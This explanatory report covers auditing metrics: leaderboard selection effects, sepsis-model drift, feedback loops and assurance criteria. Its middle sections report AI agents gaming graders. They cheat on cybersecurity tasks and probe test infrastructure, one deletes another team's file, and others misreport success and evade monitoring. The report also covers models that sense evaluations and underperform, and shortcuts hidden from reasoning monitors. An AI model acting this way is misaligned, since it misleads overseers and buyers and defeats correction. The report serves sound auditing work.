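Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

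If those 27 versions had been equally good, the best would have scored about two standard errors above its true level by luck alone. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests.

Besides luck, developers benefit from the data each contest gives them about what voters ask and prefer. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) shared 29.7%. To estimate how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues trained a model without Arena data and then with a mix that was 70% Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that may be real improvement, but a model can also learn what Arena voters like without getting better at anything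 else. The leaderboard had also silently dropped 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models had 47.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how often its model appeared. They disclose this, and also that Cohere submitted its own private variants to measure the effect.

LMArena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, disputed the findings. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024, that a developer who submits more models isn't treating others unfairly, and that scores for models nobody can use would not help the public. It also called the simulation flawed.

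The selection example suggests that this reply should be judged by which votes the leaderboard counts. If it scores the chosen version only on votes cast after the choice, the luck disappears, just as the winner among 100 drops to 1.8 on a new test. If earlier votes still count, some luck remains. Neither rule addresses versions built to please voters. In April 2025, Meta reached second place with an unreleased version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The released version later ranked 32nd.

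### Systems that exploit the grader

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicted no adversarial effects in its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate their scorer, but cautioned that this might change. It has since changed, and an AI agent that works through a task in many steps, with access to files and often the internet, can sometimes find a way to pass the check without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, without necessarily implying that the system means to deceive anyone.

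*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines cheating broadly, as any shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task. Every model the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some looked up solutions online, while others attacked systems that weren't part of the test or probed the evaluation software. One model, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems.

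Gaming can greatly inflate scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different instructions and audited all 1,518 run records. Under the ordinary instruction, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the honest pass rate was 26.1%. Cheating inflated some models' pass rates as much as fivefold, so a buyer comparing models on pass rate could be badly misled.

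Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating, but not enough to make the pass rate trustworthy. The strictest instruction, which listed forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with an instruction against it than without one. The models also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, so an auditor who looked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

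Agents that work together can copy one another's cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Rejecting the cheat was a weak deterrent, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. An auditor who finds a cheat should therefore check that it has been removed from the shared record, because a "rejected" label leaves it there for other agents to copy.

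### The December 2026 tracker

The security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable cheating rates on December 1, 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

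| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The published range for Opus 5.5, which may be a 95% interval, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top could easily change. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too wide to be chance. The results also match those of AISI, which found no clear trend between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and suspects that training methods matter more. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

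Gray Swan's rate is itself a metric, so an auditor should check what it measures. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes both fooling a scorer and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using. Deleting the file was bad behaviour, but it wouldn't inflate a benchmark score, so a buyer can't read 8.0% as the share of a model's results that are fake. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes them harder to train on. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

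Similar behaviour occurs in real work, though severe forms are less common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and seriously evaded monitoring in about another 2%. One agent reported converting a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't get to work.

### Systems that recognise a test

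Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. The test equipment worked correctly, and repeating the laboratory test would have given the same low readings. Researchers from West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, where one car emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

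An AI developer could game a metric on purpose, but a model can also distort one without anyone intending it. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology), cite evidence that leading models can detect when they are being evaluated, and sometimes what the evaluation is for. Such a model might behave more carefully during an evaluation than it would with a customer. On a test for dangerous abilities, where a high score can lead to restrictions, it might perform worse than it could. These behaviors distort the metric in opposite directions, and neither would leave a wrong answer or a damaged grader for an auditor to find.

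An auditor can make the test look more like ordinary use, or compare test results with records of actual use. Neither method is conclusive. Real users make different requests from those in the test, so a system's behaviour can differ between test and use even if it can't distinguish the two.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

An auditor might check a system's written reasoning for signs that it gamed a test, but a training accident can make that evidence unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

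During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, as measured by how often related terms appeared, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is treated as a rise in the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start would become roughly 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones would rise from 11 to 46. An auditor who tracked only the model's language would have reported a large improvement.

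The run was small and not part of any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. But in a similar Google run where the training process could no longer access the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the first run. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

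Asking the model afterwards whether it cheated isn't reliable either. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and that less than half the time they described what they had done as wrong. They often hadn't mentioned the cheating in their reasoning. Some had considered whether an action would be cheating and then taken it anyway.

### Fresh tests and paired metrics

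The simplest check is to score the system again on new questions the developer has never seen. This exposes both lucky selection and memorised answers. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 by writing GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems designed to match the public benchmark GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while many of the leading ones scored nearly as well as before.

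A system may score lower on a new test because the questions are harder, so the auditor should test several systems and look for one whose score drops much more than the others. The test also has to be large enough to detect the drop. With 500 questions in each test, a 3-point gain from gaming would probably go undetected, because the drop would be within the margin of error. A new test is also little use if the grader still has the same flaw, because the system can exploit it again.

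Paired metrics make some kinds of gaming pointless. A document screener can reach perfect sensitivity by flagging everything, but its specificity falls to zero. Gasser and colleagues call the use of several measures that constrain each other "metrics pluralism". For a hiring tool, they suggest accuracy, equal selection rates across groups, and stability across different sets of applicants. An auditor should keep the results separate rather than average them, as with the FDA's ten proposed elements.

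Pairing two metrics worked in the case of Google's accident. The count of shortcut-related terms fell while the count of shortcut-like solutions rose, and either number alone would have been misleading. Pairing protects less well if the same grader produces both numbers, since one exploit may raise both.

### Reading the run records

A final score can't show how an agent got it, but a log of the agent's actions often can. Open-Endedness Bench, from Shi and colleagues, includes an automated check for rule-breaking that relies on the agent's actions rather than its own account of them. A language model votes three times on whether an action broke a quoted rule, and a program confirms that each excerpt the model cites appears in the log.

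Shi and colleagues validated the automated check on PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. PostTrainBench's own audit had already reached verdicts on 90 of the 91 runs and found cheating in 11. The automated check flagged 10 of those 11. The record of the run it missed did not include the script that prepared the training data.

With only 11 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. The automated check also flagged 13 other runs, at least 12 of which the auditors had cleared. Those flags may still be correct, because the auditors looked only for training on test questions and using a forbidden model, while the check also counts things like rerunning the same recipe and keeping the luckiest result. A buyer could reasonably use the check to decide which runs a person should read,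 but not to disqualify anyone.

Nobody knows how well the check would work against an agent trained to evade it. The agents in these runs had no information about the check, and Shi and colleagues name testing it against an evasive agent as the next step. The check is also slow, with a median of 652 language model calls per run.

The records also show that agents' own reports are unreliable. On two other benchmarks that logged every true result, only 16% and 29% of the experiments that agents described as improvements had beaten their best result so far. Many of these errors may come from misreading noisy results rather than cheating, but an auditor who relied on the agents' summaries would still be misled.

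How much cheating a review finds depends heavily on the reviewer and the models. According to Kouremetis, an earlier NIST review found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Kouremetis's much higher figures may partly reflect newer models and different conditions. People checked every case that NIST's tool reported, but NIST says the tool could have missed others. AISI also treats its figures as lower bounds. A review that finds no cheating is therefore weak evidence without an estimate of how much cheating it would have caught.

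An auditor can get that estimate by planting shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into command-line tasks, so a program can check with certainty whether an agent used one. An auditor could run a log reviewer on the same tasks and count how many of the known cheats it finds. This would measure how well the reviewer catches planted shortcuts, but agents may also find shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

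### Every submission, and no warning

An auditor can't tell from log review that a developer ran 27 honest tests and reported only one; the auditor also needs the other 26 results. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every result permanently, including those for private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Once the number of attempts is public, anyone can estimate how much of the winner's lead is due to luck.

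This works on a leaderboard because the organiser sees every submission. It works much less well on a public benchmark, which a developer can run privately many times. An auditor can ask for the internal logs but would have trouble proving they are complete.

Unannounced rescoring is the best way to catch a developer that submits one version of a system and sells another. The auditor buys access as an ordinary customer, at a time the developer doesn't know, and reruns the test. This would have caught the difference between the submitted and released versions of Llama 4 Maverick. It may also help with systems that recognise tests, provided the requests look like normal use, which standard benchmark questions usually don't. There is little evidence on how often rescoring catches gaming in AI. It would also flag honest updates, so the auditor has to establish which version answered before alleging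 gaming.

### The measurement trap

Gasser and colleagues doubt that better tests can solve the problem. They argue that measurements of AI, unlike measurements of a bridge, affect the thing measured. Developers build their training around benchmarks, and the score can become part of the reward that shapes the model. A teacher who teaches to the test has to work out what the examiners want and change the lessons, but in AI training the adjustment can happen automatically. Replacing a benchmark that is no longer useful with a harder one only restarts the process.

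They conclude that measurement is unstable rather than useless, and that institutions should plan for that instability. They want several evaluators with different incentives to review every major evaluation, which would expire unless someone showed that it still works. Warning signs would include scores that suddenly approach the maximum, leading systems that become hard to tell apart, and benchmark gains with no matching gains in real use. They also want oversight to rely less on numerical targets and more on engineers, outside researchers and affected people regularly asking who the system is harming.

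Metrics that nobody audits get gamed too. Banks submitted false LIBOR estimates for years with no independent audit to adapt to. Developers who submitted models to Chatbot Arena were competing for publicity and customers, not trying to satisfy a regulator. The incentive to game a metric comes from whatever depends on the score, so it remains when the audit is removed. Numbers also give outsiders something to check that discussion doesn't. The old model's figure for the same portfolio exposed JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model, and a review panel without such a figure would have had to take the bank's word.

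Calling the decay of metrics "inevitable" also seems too strong. In the selection example with normal errors, choosing by score kept improving true quality, even though the score overstated it by more and more. Gaming also depends on how many opportunities a task offers. On PostTrainBench, the automated check flagged 10 of 14 runs that trained models to use software tools, but none of the 15 that trained them for the mathematics exam AIME. A task with fewer opportunities for gaming won't stay safe forever, but it gives an auditor more time.

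Gasser and colleagues are most clearly right about measures that enter training. Google's penalty damaged a source of evidence that had been informative until training acted on it. The same could happen to Open-Endedness Bench or Gray Swan's scenarios if developers began rewarding models for good results on them. A good score on a measure used in training is no longer an independent check, so an auditor should keep at least one measure that the developer has never trained or selected on, and ask for evidence of this.

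## How can a metric's meaning change after deployment?

A metric's meaning can change after a buyer approves a system, even if nobody games the metric. Suppose a hospital's alert system had a positive predictive value of 53% in testing and has 27% a year later. The system may be working worse, perhaps because a laboratory now reports its results in different units. Or it may work exactly as before, while the patients, the definition of a case, or how doctors respond to alerts has changed. The second case is drift in meaning, where the formula stays the same but a value of 27% supports a different conclusion about the system than it would have in testing. Drift in meaning can also hide a real decline by keeping the value steady while the system gets worse.

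An auditor distinguishes a fall in performance from a change in the metric's meaning by asking whether the metric's value would have changed if everything except the system had stayed the same. This requires checking several possible causes.

### New patients and new definitions

Positive predictive value falls when a condition becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity don't change, as in the document screener example. AUC doesn't depend on how common the condition is, but it does depend on how much the patients differ from one another. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits. The model's AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency patients range from barely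 ill to dying, so they are easier to rank by risk than intensive care patients, nearly all of whom are at high risk. If a hospital started using the model in intensive care as well, the overall AUC would fall even though the model had not deteriorated.

The definition of the outcome can change too. Doctors defined sepsis in 1991 as an inflammatory response to infection, added more signs and laboratory markers in 2001, and moved to a definition based on organ dysfunction in 2016, according to *Sepsis in Burns*. *Different patient case mix* (Weiss, Huber-Lang and colleagues, 2009) applied the first two definitions, published in 1992 and 2003, to the same 742 surgical patients. Under the newer definition, the number with septic shock rose from 162 to 205, and their death rate fell from 27% to 22%. The newer definition added 46 patients, only two of whom died. A hospital that switched definitions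 between two annual reports could have reported a five-point fall in its death rate from septic shock without treating anyone differently.

Some revisions matter less. In *Epidemiology of sepsis and septic shock in intensive care units*, 530 patients met the older sepsis criteria and 569 met the 2016 criteria, with 501 meeting both. But even small choices can affect a score, so an auditor can't assume that a revision is harmless. The 2016 definition doesn't specify when sepsis begins, so Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, compared three models under three readings of the onset time. Changing the reading moved AUC by up to 6 points, while changing the model moved it by 1 to 5. The best model under the least favourable reading (0.829) scored below the worst model under the most favourable one (0.844).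 Much of the difference came from which patients each reading excluded.

Dutta and colleagues found an even wider spread across three definitions in current use. The same predictions had an AUC of 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the 2016 definition and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. This spread makes it harder to judge how much Epic improved its model. The first version had an AUC of 0.63 in Michigan and the second had 0.89 here, but the two studies used different definitions and patients. A study that Dutta and colleagues cite compared both versions under the 2016 definition and found AUCs of 0.77 and 0.90, an improvement about half as large as the difference between 0.63 and 0.89.

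### Selective checking, new graders and new uses

Hospitals usually verify a diagnosis in only some patients, and they are more likely to do so after a positive test. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a test flags 80 of them, for a true sensitivity of 80%. Doctors biopsy everyone flagged and half of the rest, so they find 80 flagged cases and 10 missed ones, and measured sensitivity is 89%. If the hospital then saves money by biopsying only a tenth of the unflagged patients, doctors find two missed cases and measured sensitivity rises to 98%, although true sensitivity is still 80%. An auditor who sees sensitivity improve should check whether the hospital still verifies the same share of unflagged patients.

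Replacing the grader has a similar effect. The LLM judge in the earlier worked example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, passed 62% of answers when 60% were correct. If an update from the judge's supplier lowers its specificity to 0.70, the pass rate becomes 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30, or 66%. The four-point increase comes entirely from the judge becoming more lenient, but it could be mistaken for an improvement in the system being graded.

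If the auditor corrects for the judge's errors using the old error rates, the false gain grows from four points to almost six. The formula gives (0.66 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70, or about 66%, where the corrected figure used to be 60%. With the new specificity, the formula gives 0.36/0.60, which is 60% again.

A metric's meaning can also change when people find new uses for a system. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of simple questions correctly and 60% of hard ones. As users begin to trust it with harder work, its accuracy will fall, from 84% when a fifth of the questions are hard to 75% when half are. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software may use the same model very differently, so one overall figure may describe neither group well. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning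 algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) lists similar problems for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Doctors might run it too early in a stay, or only on difficult cases. Reporting results separately for each use solves part of this problem, provided someone records what each use was.

### When the system changes the outcome

The most awkward cause of a change in a metric's meaning is the system's own success. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without help, and a model raises an alert for 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. In silent testing, when nobody acts on the alerts, the model's positive predictive value is 80/150, or 53%, and its sensitivity is 80%.

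The hospital then turns the alerts on without changing the model, and the treatment they prompt saves half of the 80. Only 40 of the 150 flagged patients deteriorate, and the records count the 40 saved patients as false alarms, so positive predictive value falls to 27%. Sixty patients deteriorate in total, 40 of them flagged, so sensitivity falls to 67%.

| What treatment does | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Patients who deteriorate |
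|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 80% | 100 |
| Saves half of the 80 | 27% | 67% | 60 |
| Saves 72 of the 80 | 5% | 29% | 28 |
| Saves nobody and harms 20 of the 70 false alarms | 67% | 83% | 120 |

The model's scores fall as the treatment becomes more effective, and they are highest when acting on its output does harm. An auditor who saw only the middle two columns would rank the four cases in exactly the wrong order.

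Medical researchers Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025), Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues worry that doctors will abandon a successful model because it seems inaccurate.

They also describe the opposite, a self-fulfilling prophecy. In their example, a model predicts that certain transplant patients with lung failure have a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get one, and they die. A model retrained on those records puts similar patients' chance of survival at zero.

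van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. In their example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy only to patients whom a model expects to live longest, which means those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped, they die sooner, and the model separates the two groups better than ever.

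Van Amsterdam and colleagues' proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. In this case, a change in AUC can mean benefit or harm, depending on what doctors did before and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. A falling AUC means the model is helping if nobody used to get the treatment and high-risk patients now do, but it means harm if everybody used to get it. They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for deciding treatment. Many monitoring plans nevertheless treat stable calibration as success.

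### Performative prediction

The same thing happens outside medicine. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts were bound to fail because people would act on them. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020 as "performative prediction", which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review. Conventional theory measures a model's average error on a fixed population. Performative prediction lets the population depend on the model. Write *D*(*θ*) for the data that people generate when model *θ* is in use, and suppose *θ* replaces an older model *φ*. The new model's error is then

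Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))]

The first term is the new model's error on data shaped by the old model, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by the new model's effect on people, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing it "steering". A video site can make its predictions more accurate by learning what viewers like or by showing them so much of one thing that they end up watching it, and an accuracy score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

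Retraining may not expose the problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a borrower's chance of default is 5% plus half of whatever the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 5%, then 7.5% of borrowers default. After retraining, it predicts 7.5%, and 8.75% default. The predictions eventually settle at 10%, where exactly 10% default and the model is perfectly calibrated, even though half of those defaults happen only because of the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model performatively stable and compare it to an echo chamber, because the data it produces can never refute it.

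Retraining an alert system can undo its benefit. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that the new model estimates a patient's risk given that doctors have acted on the old score. In the example above, it would learn that the 150 flagged patients have a 27% risk instead of 53%. If the hospital treats only patients above 40%, it will stop treating them, and the 40 it used to save will deteriorate. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining. A second system can cause the same problem. A mortality model lost 8% to 15% of specificity when it was trained after a kidney-injury model was in use.

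### The remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to withhold the scores from some patients at random and test the model on them. These patients get normal care, so their outcomes show what happens without the model. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that most clinical models will need such a group if they are to stay accurate. But if the model works, patients in this group are worse off. If alerts were withheld from 500 patients in the example, about 20 would deteriorate when treatment would have prevented it. The comparison would still be imprecise, because the difference of 4 percentage points in the rate of deterioration would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points.

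Asking for volunteers is fairer to individuals, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model retrained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Withholding scores from whole hospitals makes care depend on where people live. If a hospital has already decided that withholding scores from some patients is acceptable, *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to calculate the group size that best balances harm to those patients against the accuracy of the next model.

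Another option is to monitor only the patients who didn't get the treatment, since it couldn't have changed their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can work for calibration if doctors' choices depend only on recorded information, or if the influence of anything unrecorded stays constant. It doesn't work for AUC without further adjustment, because the untreated patients are mostly low-risk. It also fails when doctors trust the model most, because if they treat all 150 flagged patients, there are no untreated patients with high scores left to check those scores against.

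Developers can also build models that predict a patient's outcome both with and without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues favour these models, which ideally need data from randomised trials and otherwise depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check. A trial that randomly assigns the alert system to some hospitals measures whether patients do better, which is what people want to know. But the trial may take years, and the model may be out of date by then.

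At a minimum, an auditor should ask for a baseline from silent running, a record of which alerts staff saw and acted on, and the total number of bad outcomes. The fall from 100 deteriorations to 60 doesn't prove that the model helped, because something else may have changed that year. But given that fall, a predictive value of 27% isn't a good enough reason to switch off the system.

### Testing whether equal scores mean the same

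Psychologists have a formal test for drift in meaning. A measure has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the construct get the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to and whenever they take the test. Write *X* for the score, *C* for the construct and *G* for the group or date. The condition is

P(*X* | *C*, *G*) = P(*X* | *C*)

The cost-based care algorithm failed this condition between groups because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Changing the definition of septic shock violates it over time, since a patient in the same state could count as a case under one definition but not the other.

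Nobody can observe *C* directly, so testers usually check one question at a time, using the rest of the test as a stand-in for *C*. They match people from two groups who have similar total scores, then compare how often each group gets the question right. A gap that remains after matching is called differential item functioning. It suggests that the question measures something besides the shared ability.

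An auditor can compare how older and newer AI models with similar scores on the rest of a benchmark do on a particular question. If 50% of the older models and 80% of the newer ones answer it correctly, the newer ones may have seen it in training. The comparison requires a fair number of models, and models from the same developer don't count as independent.

The method finds questions that behave differently from the others, so it misses a change that affects all of them equally. If a judge becomes more lenient on every question, the total rises along with the score on each question, and matching on the total hides the change. Detecting it requires something from outside the test whose correct score is already known.

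### What to monitor

That outside reference can be a frozen anchor set, a fixed set of saved outputs with labels that experts have agreed on. Before a new version of the judge goes into use, it grades this set. In the earlier example, the old judge would pass about 40 of 200 wrong answers and the new one about 60, a difference too large to blame on chance. With only 50 wrong answers, the counts would be 10 and 15, and the auditor probably couldn't rule out chance. Over time, systems start making new kinds of mistakes that the anchor set doesn't cover, so experts need to agree on labels for a fresh sample from time to time. To check separately whether the system itself has changed, auditors can run the current system on fixed questions, as the FDA has suggested for medical chatbots.

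All of this depends on version records that give the auditor the date of every change to the judge, its instructions, the pass mark, the definition of the outcome, and the rule for deciding which cases to check. Such records may be hard to find. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 open-source projects that showed some concern for fairness, privacy or similar principles. The developers generally didn't log the metrics for those principles, so an auditor couldn't reconstruct how the metrics had changed.

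To detect a change in who or what the system deals with, many banks use the population stability index. An analyst divides inputs or scores into bands and compares each band's current share, *a*, with its original share, *e*:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large shift. Suppose a hospital's patients were 60% low-risk, 30% medium-risk and 10% high-risk, and are now 50%, 30% and 20%. The index is 0.09, below the threshold for concern, although the share of high-risk patients has doubled. An index computed on inputs also can't detect a new definition or a replaced judge, since neither changes the inputs.

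Control charts track the metric itself. The simplest raises an alarm when a result is more than three standard errors from its expected value. The limit is wide because repeated checking produces false alarms. Someone who tests every week at the usual 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with about 13% for the three-standard-error limit. But a wide limit is slow to detect small changes. If a judge grades 500 answers a week and normally passes 62%, the limit is 6.5 points either way. If the underlying pass rate then rises to 66%, each week has about a 12% chance of setting off the alarm, so detection takes eight weeks on average.

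A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small deviations. With *x* as the week's pass rate in percent, the running total is

*C*(this week) = max(0, *C*(last week) + *x* − 63)

In ordinary weeks, the total falls back towards zero. At 66%, it grows by about three points a week, so an alarm set at 11 points goes off about four weeks after the change. False alarms are about as rare as with the simpler chart's upper limit. Sequential tests extend this idea by setting the chance of any false alarm over a whole period, no matter how often someone checks the results.

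### How well monitoring works

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Feng and colleagues (2023) simulated a readmission model whose users closely followed its advice. After 500 patients, they raised the true risk, either for everyone or only for a subgroup, and compared how quickly different CUSUM charts detected the change. Each chart had at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. A naive chart, which tracked predictive values without allowing for treatment, was the fastest when the risk rose for everyone, but mainly because treatment had already lowered the predictive value. In other cases it was among the slowest.

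The most sensitive of the charts that accounted for treatment checked whether the model's predictions were too extreme for any subgroup. This chart is harder to explain to a manager than a predictive value, and it can raise an alarm over a flaw that the model had from the start. Randomising the treatment sped up detection when the risk had changed for patients who got a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the risk had changed for those who didn't.

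Feng and colleagues also tested their 2022 method on real records, using a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version of the model that they kept retraining stayed well calibrated. An alarm like this doesn't identify what changed, so somebody still has to find out whether the cause was the patients, their care or the way staff recorded nausea. Dutta and colleagues tracked Epic's model every week for over five months and found no drift, but no doctor could see its scores, so the study couldn't have detected the effects of acting on them.

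### When to validate the metric again

An auditor can ask an organisation to commit in advance to revalidating its metric, and not just its model, when any of these things happen:

- The grader, its instructions or the pass mark changes.
- The definition of the outcome changes, or the share of cases that anyone checks.
- People start using the system for a new task or a new group.
- Staff begin to act on scores that they used to ignore, or get a better treatment to offer.
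- The anchor set, the stability index or a control chart crosses its limit.

A fixed review date can catch changes that nobody noticed, and the 2011 banking guidance similarly required an annual review of every model. Vadlamani and colleagues would go further and treat auditing as continuous statistical monitoring, but they acknowledge that correct answers may arrive late or never. For the alert system, an occasional random comparison would be informative, though it would take much more work than monthly charts of predictive value, which would be close to meaningless.

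When the grader or the definition has changed, the organisation should score the same set of outputs both ways and publish both results. The difference between them is due to the new grader or definition, not the system. The organisation can then rescore its older results, or mark a break in the series and start again. These steps require the old outputs and a working copy of the old grader, which may no longer exist if the company rents its grader from a supplier.

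## What can be certified about a metric, and what do laws and standards require?

An organisation that revalidates its metric after every change still has to convince buyers and regulators who didn't see the work. It can ask an independent party to conclude, with a stated level of confidence, whether a claim meets given criteria. Accountants call this assurance. Their rules directly address whether the criteria themselves are good ones, which most AI laws leave vague.

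### Suitable criteria

The main rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information. Before accepting a job, the practitioner must decide whether the criteria for evaluating the subject are suitable. If they aren't, and the client won't change them, the practitioner must decline unless the law requires the work. A practitioner who discovers after accepting the job that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing, and can't give an unqualified conclusion if they continue.

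Suitable criteria have five characteristics. If an insurer is considering a customer service chatbot whose maker reports that an LLM judge rated 88% of its answers correct, that figure could fail on all five.

| Characteristic | What suitable criteria do | What could be wrong with the 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Produce information that helps the intended users decide | The maker tested questions about phone contracts, and the insurer's customers ask about claims. |
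| Completeness | Omit nothing likely to affect the decision | The chatbot passed 300 of 1,000 questions to staff, and the maker left those out. It got 616 of the other 700 right, which is only 62% of all the questions. |
| Reliability | Give reasonably consistent results when different practitioners apply them | The maker doesn't define "correct" or name the version of the judge. |
| Neutrality | Produce information free from bias | The judge favours long answers, and the chatbot writes long answers. |
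| Understandability | Produce information that users can understand | Readers may think the chatbot solved 88% of customers' problems. |

The maker could fix most of these faults with a better definition and fuller reporting. Relevance is harder to fix because it depends on the buyer. The IAASB notes that criteria can suit one set of circumstances and not another, so a metric that a practitioner accepted for a phone company may not suit an insurer.

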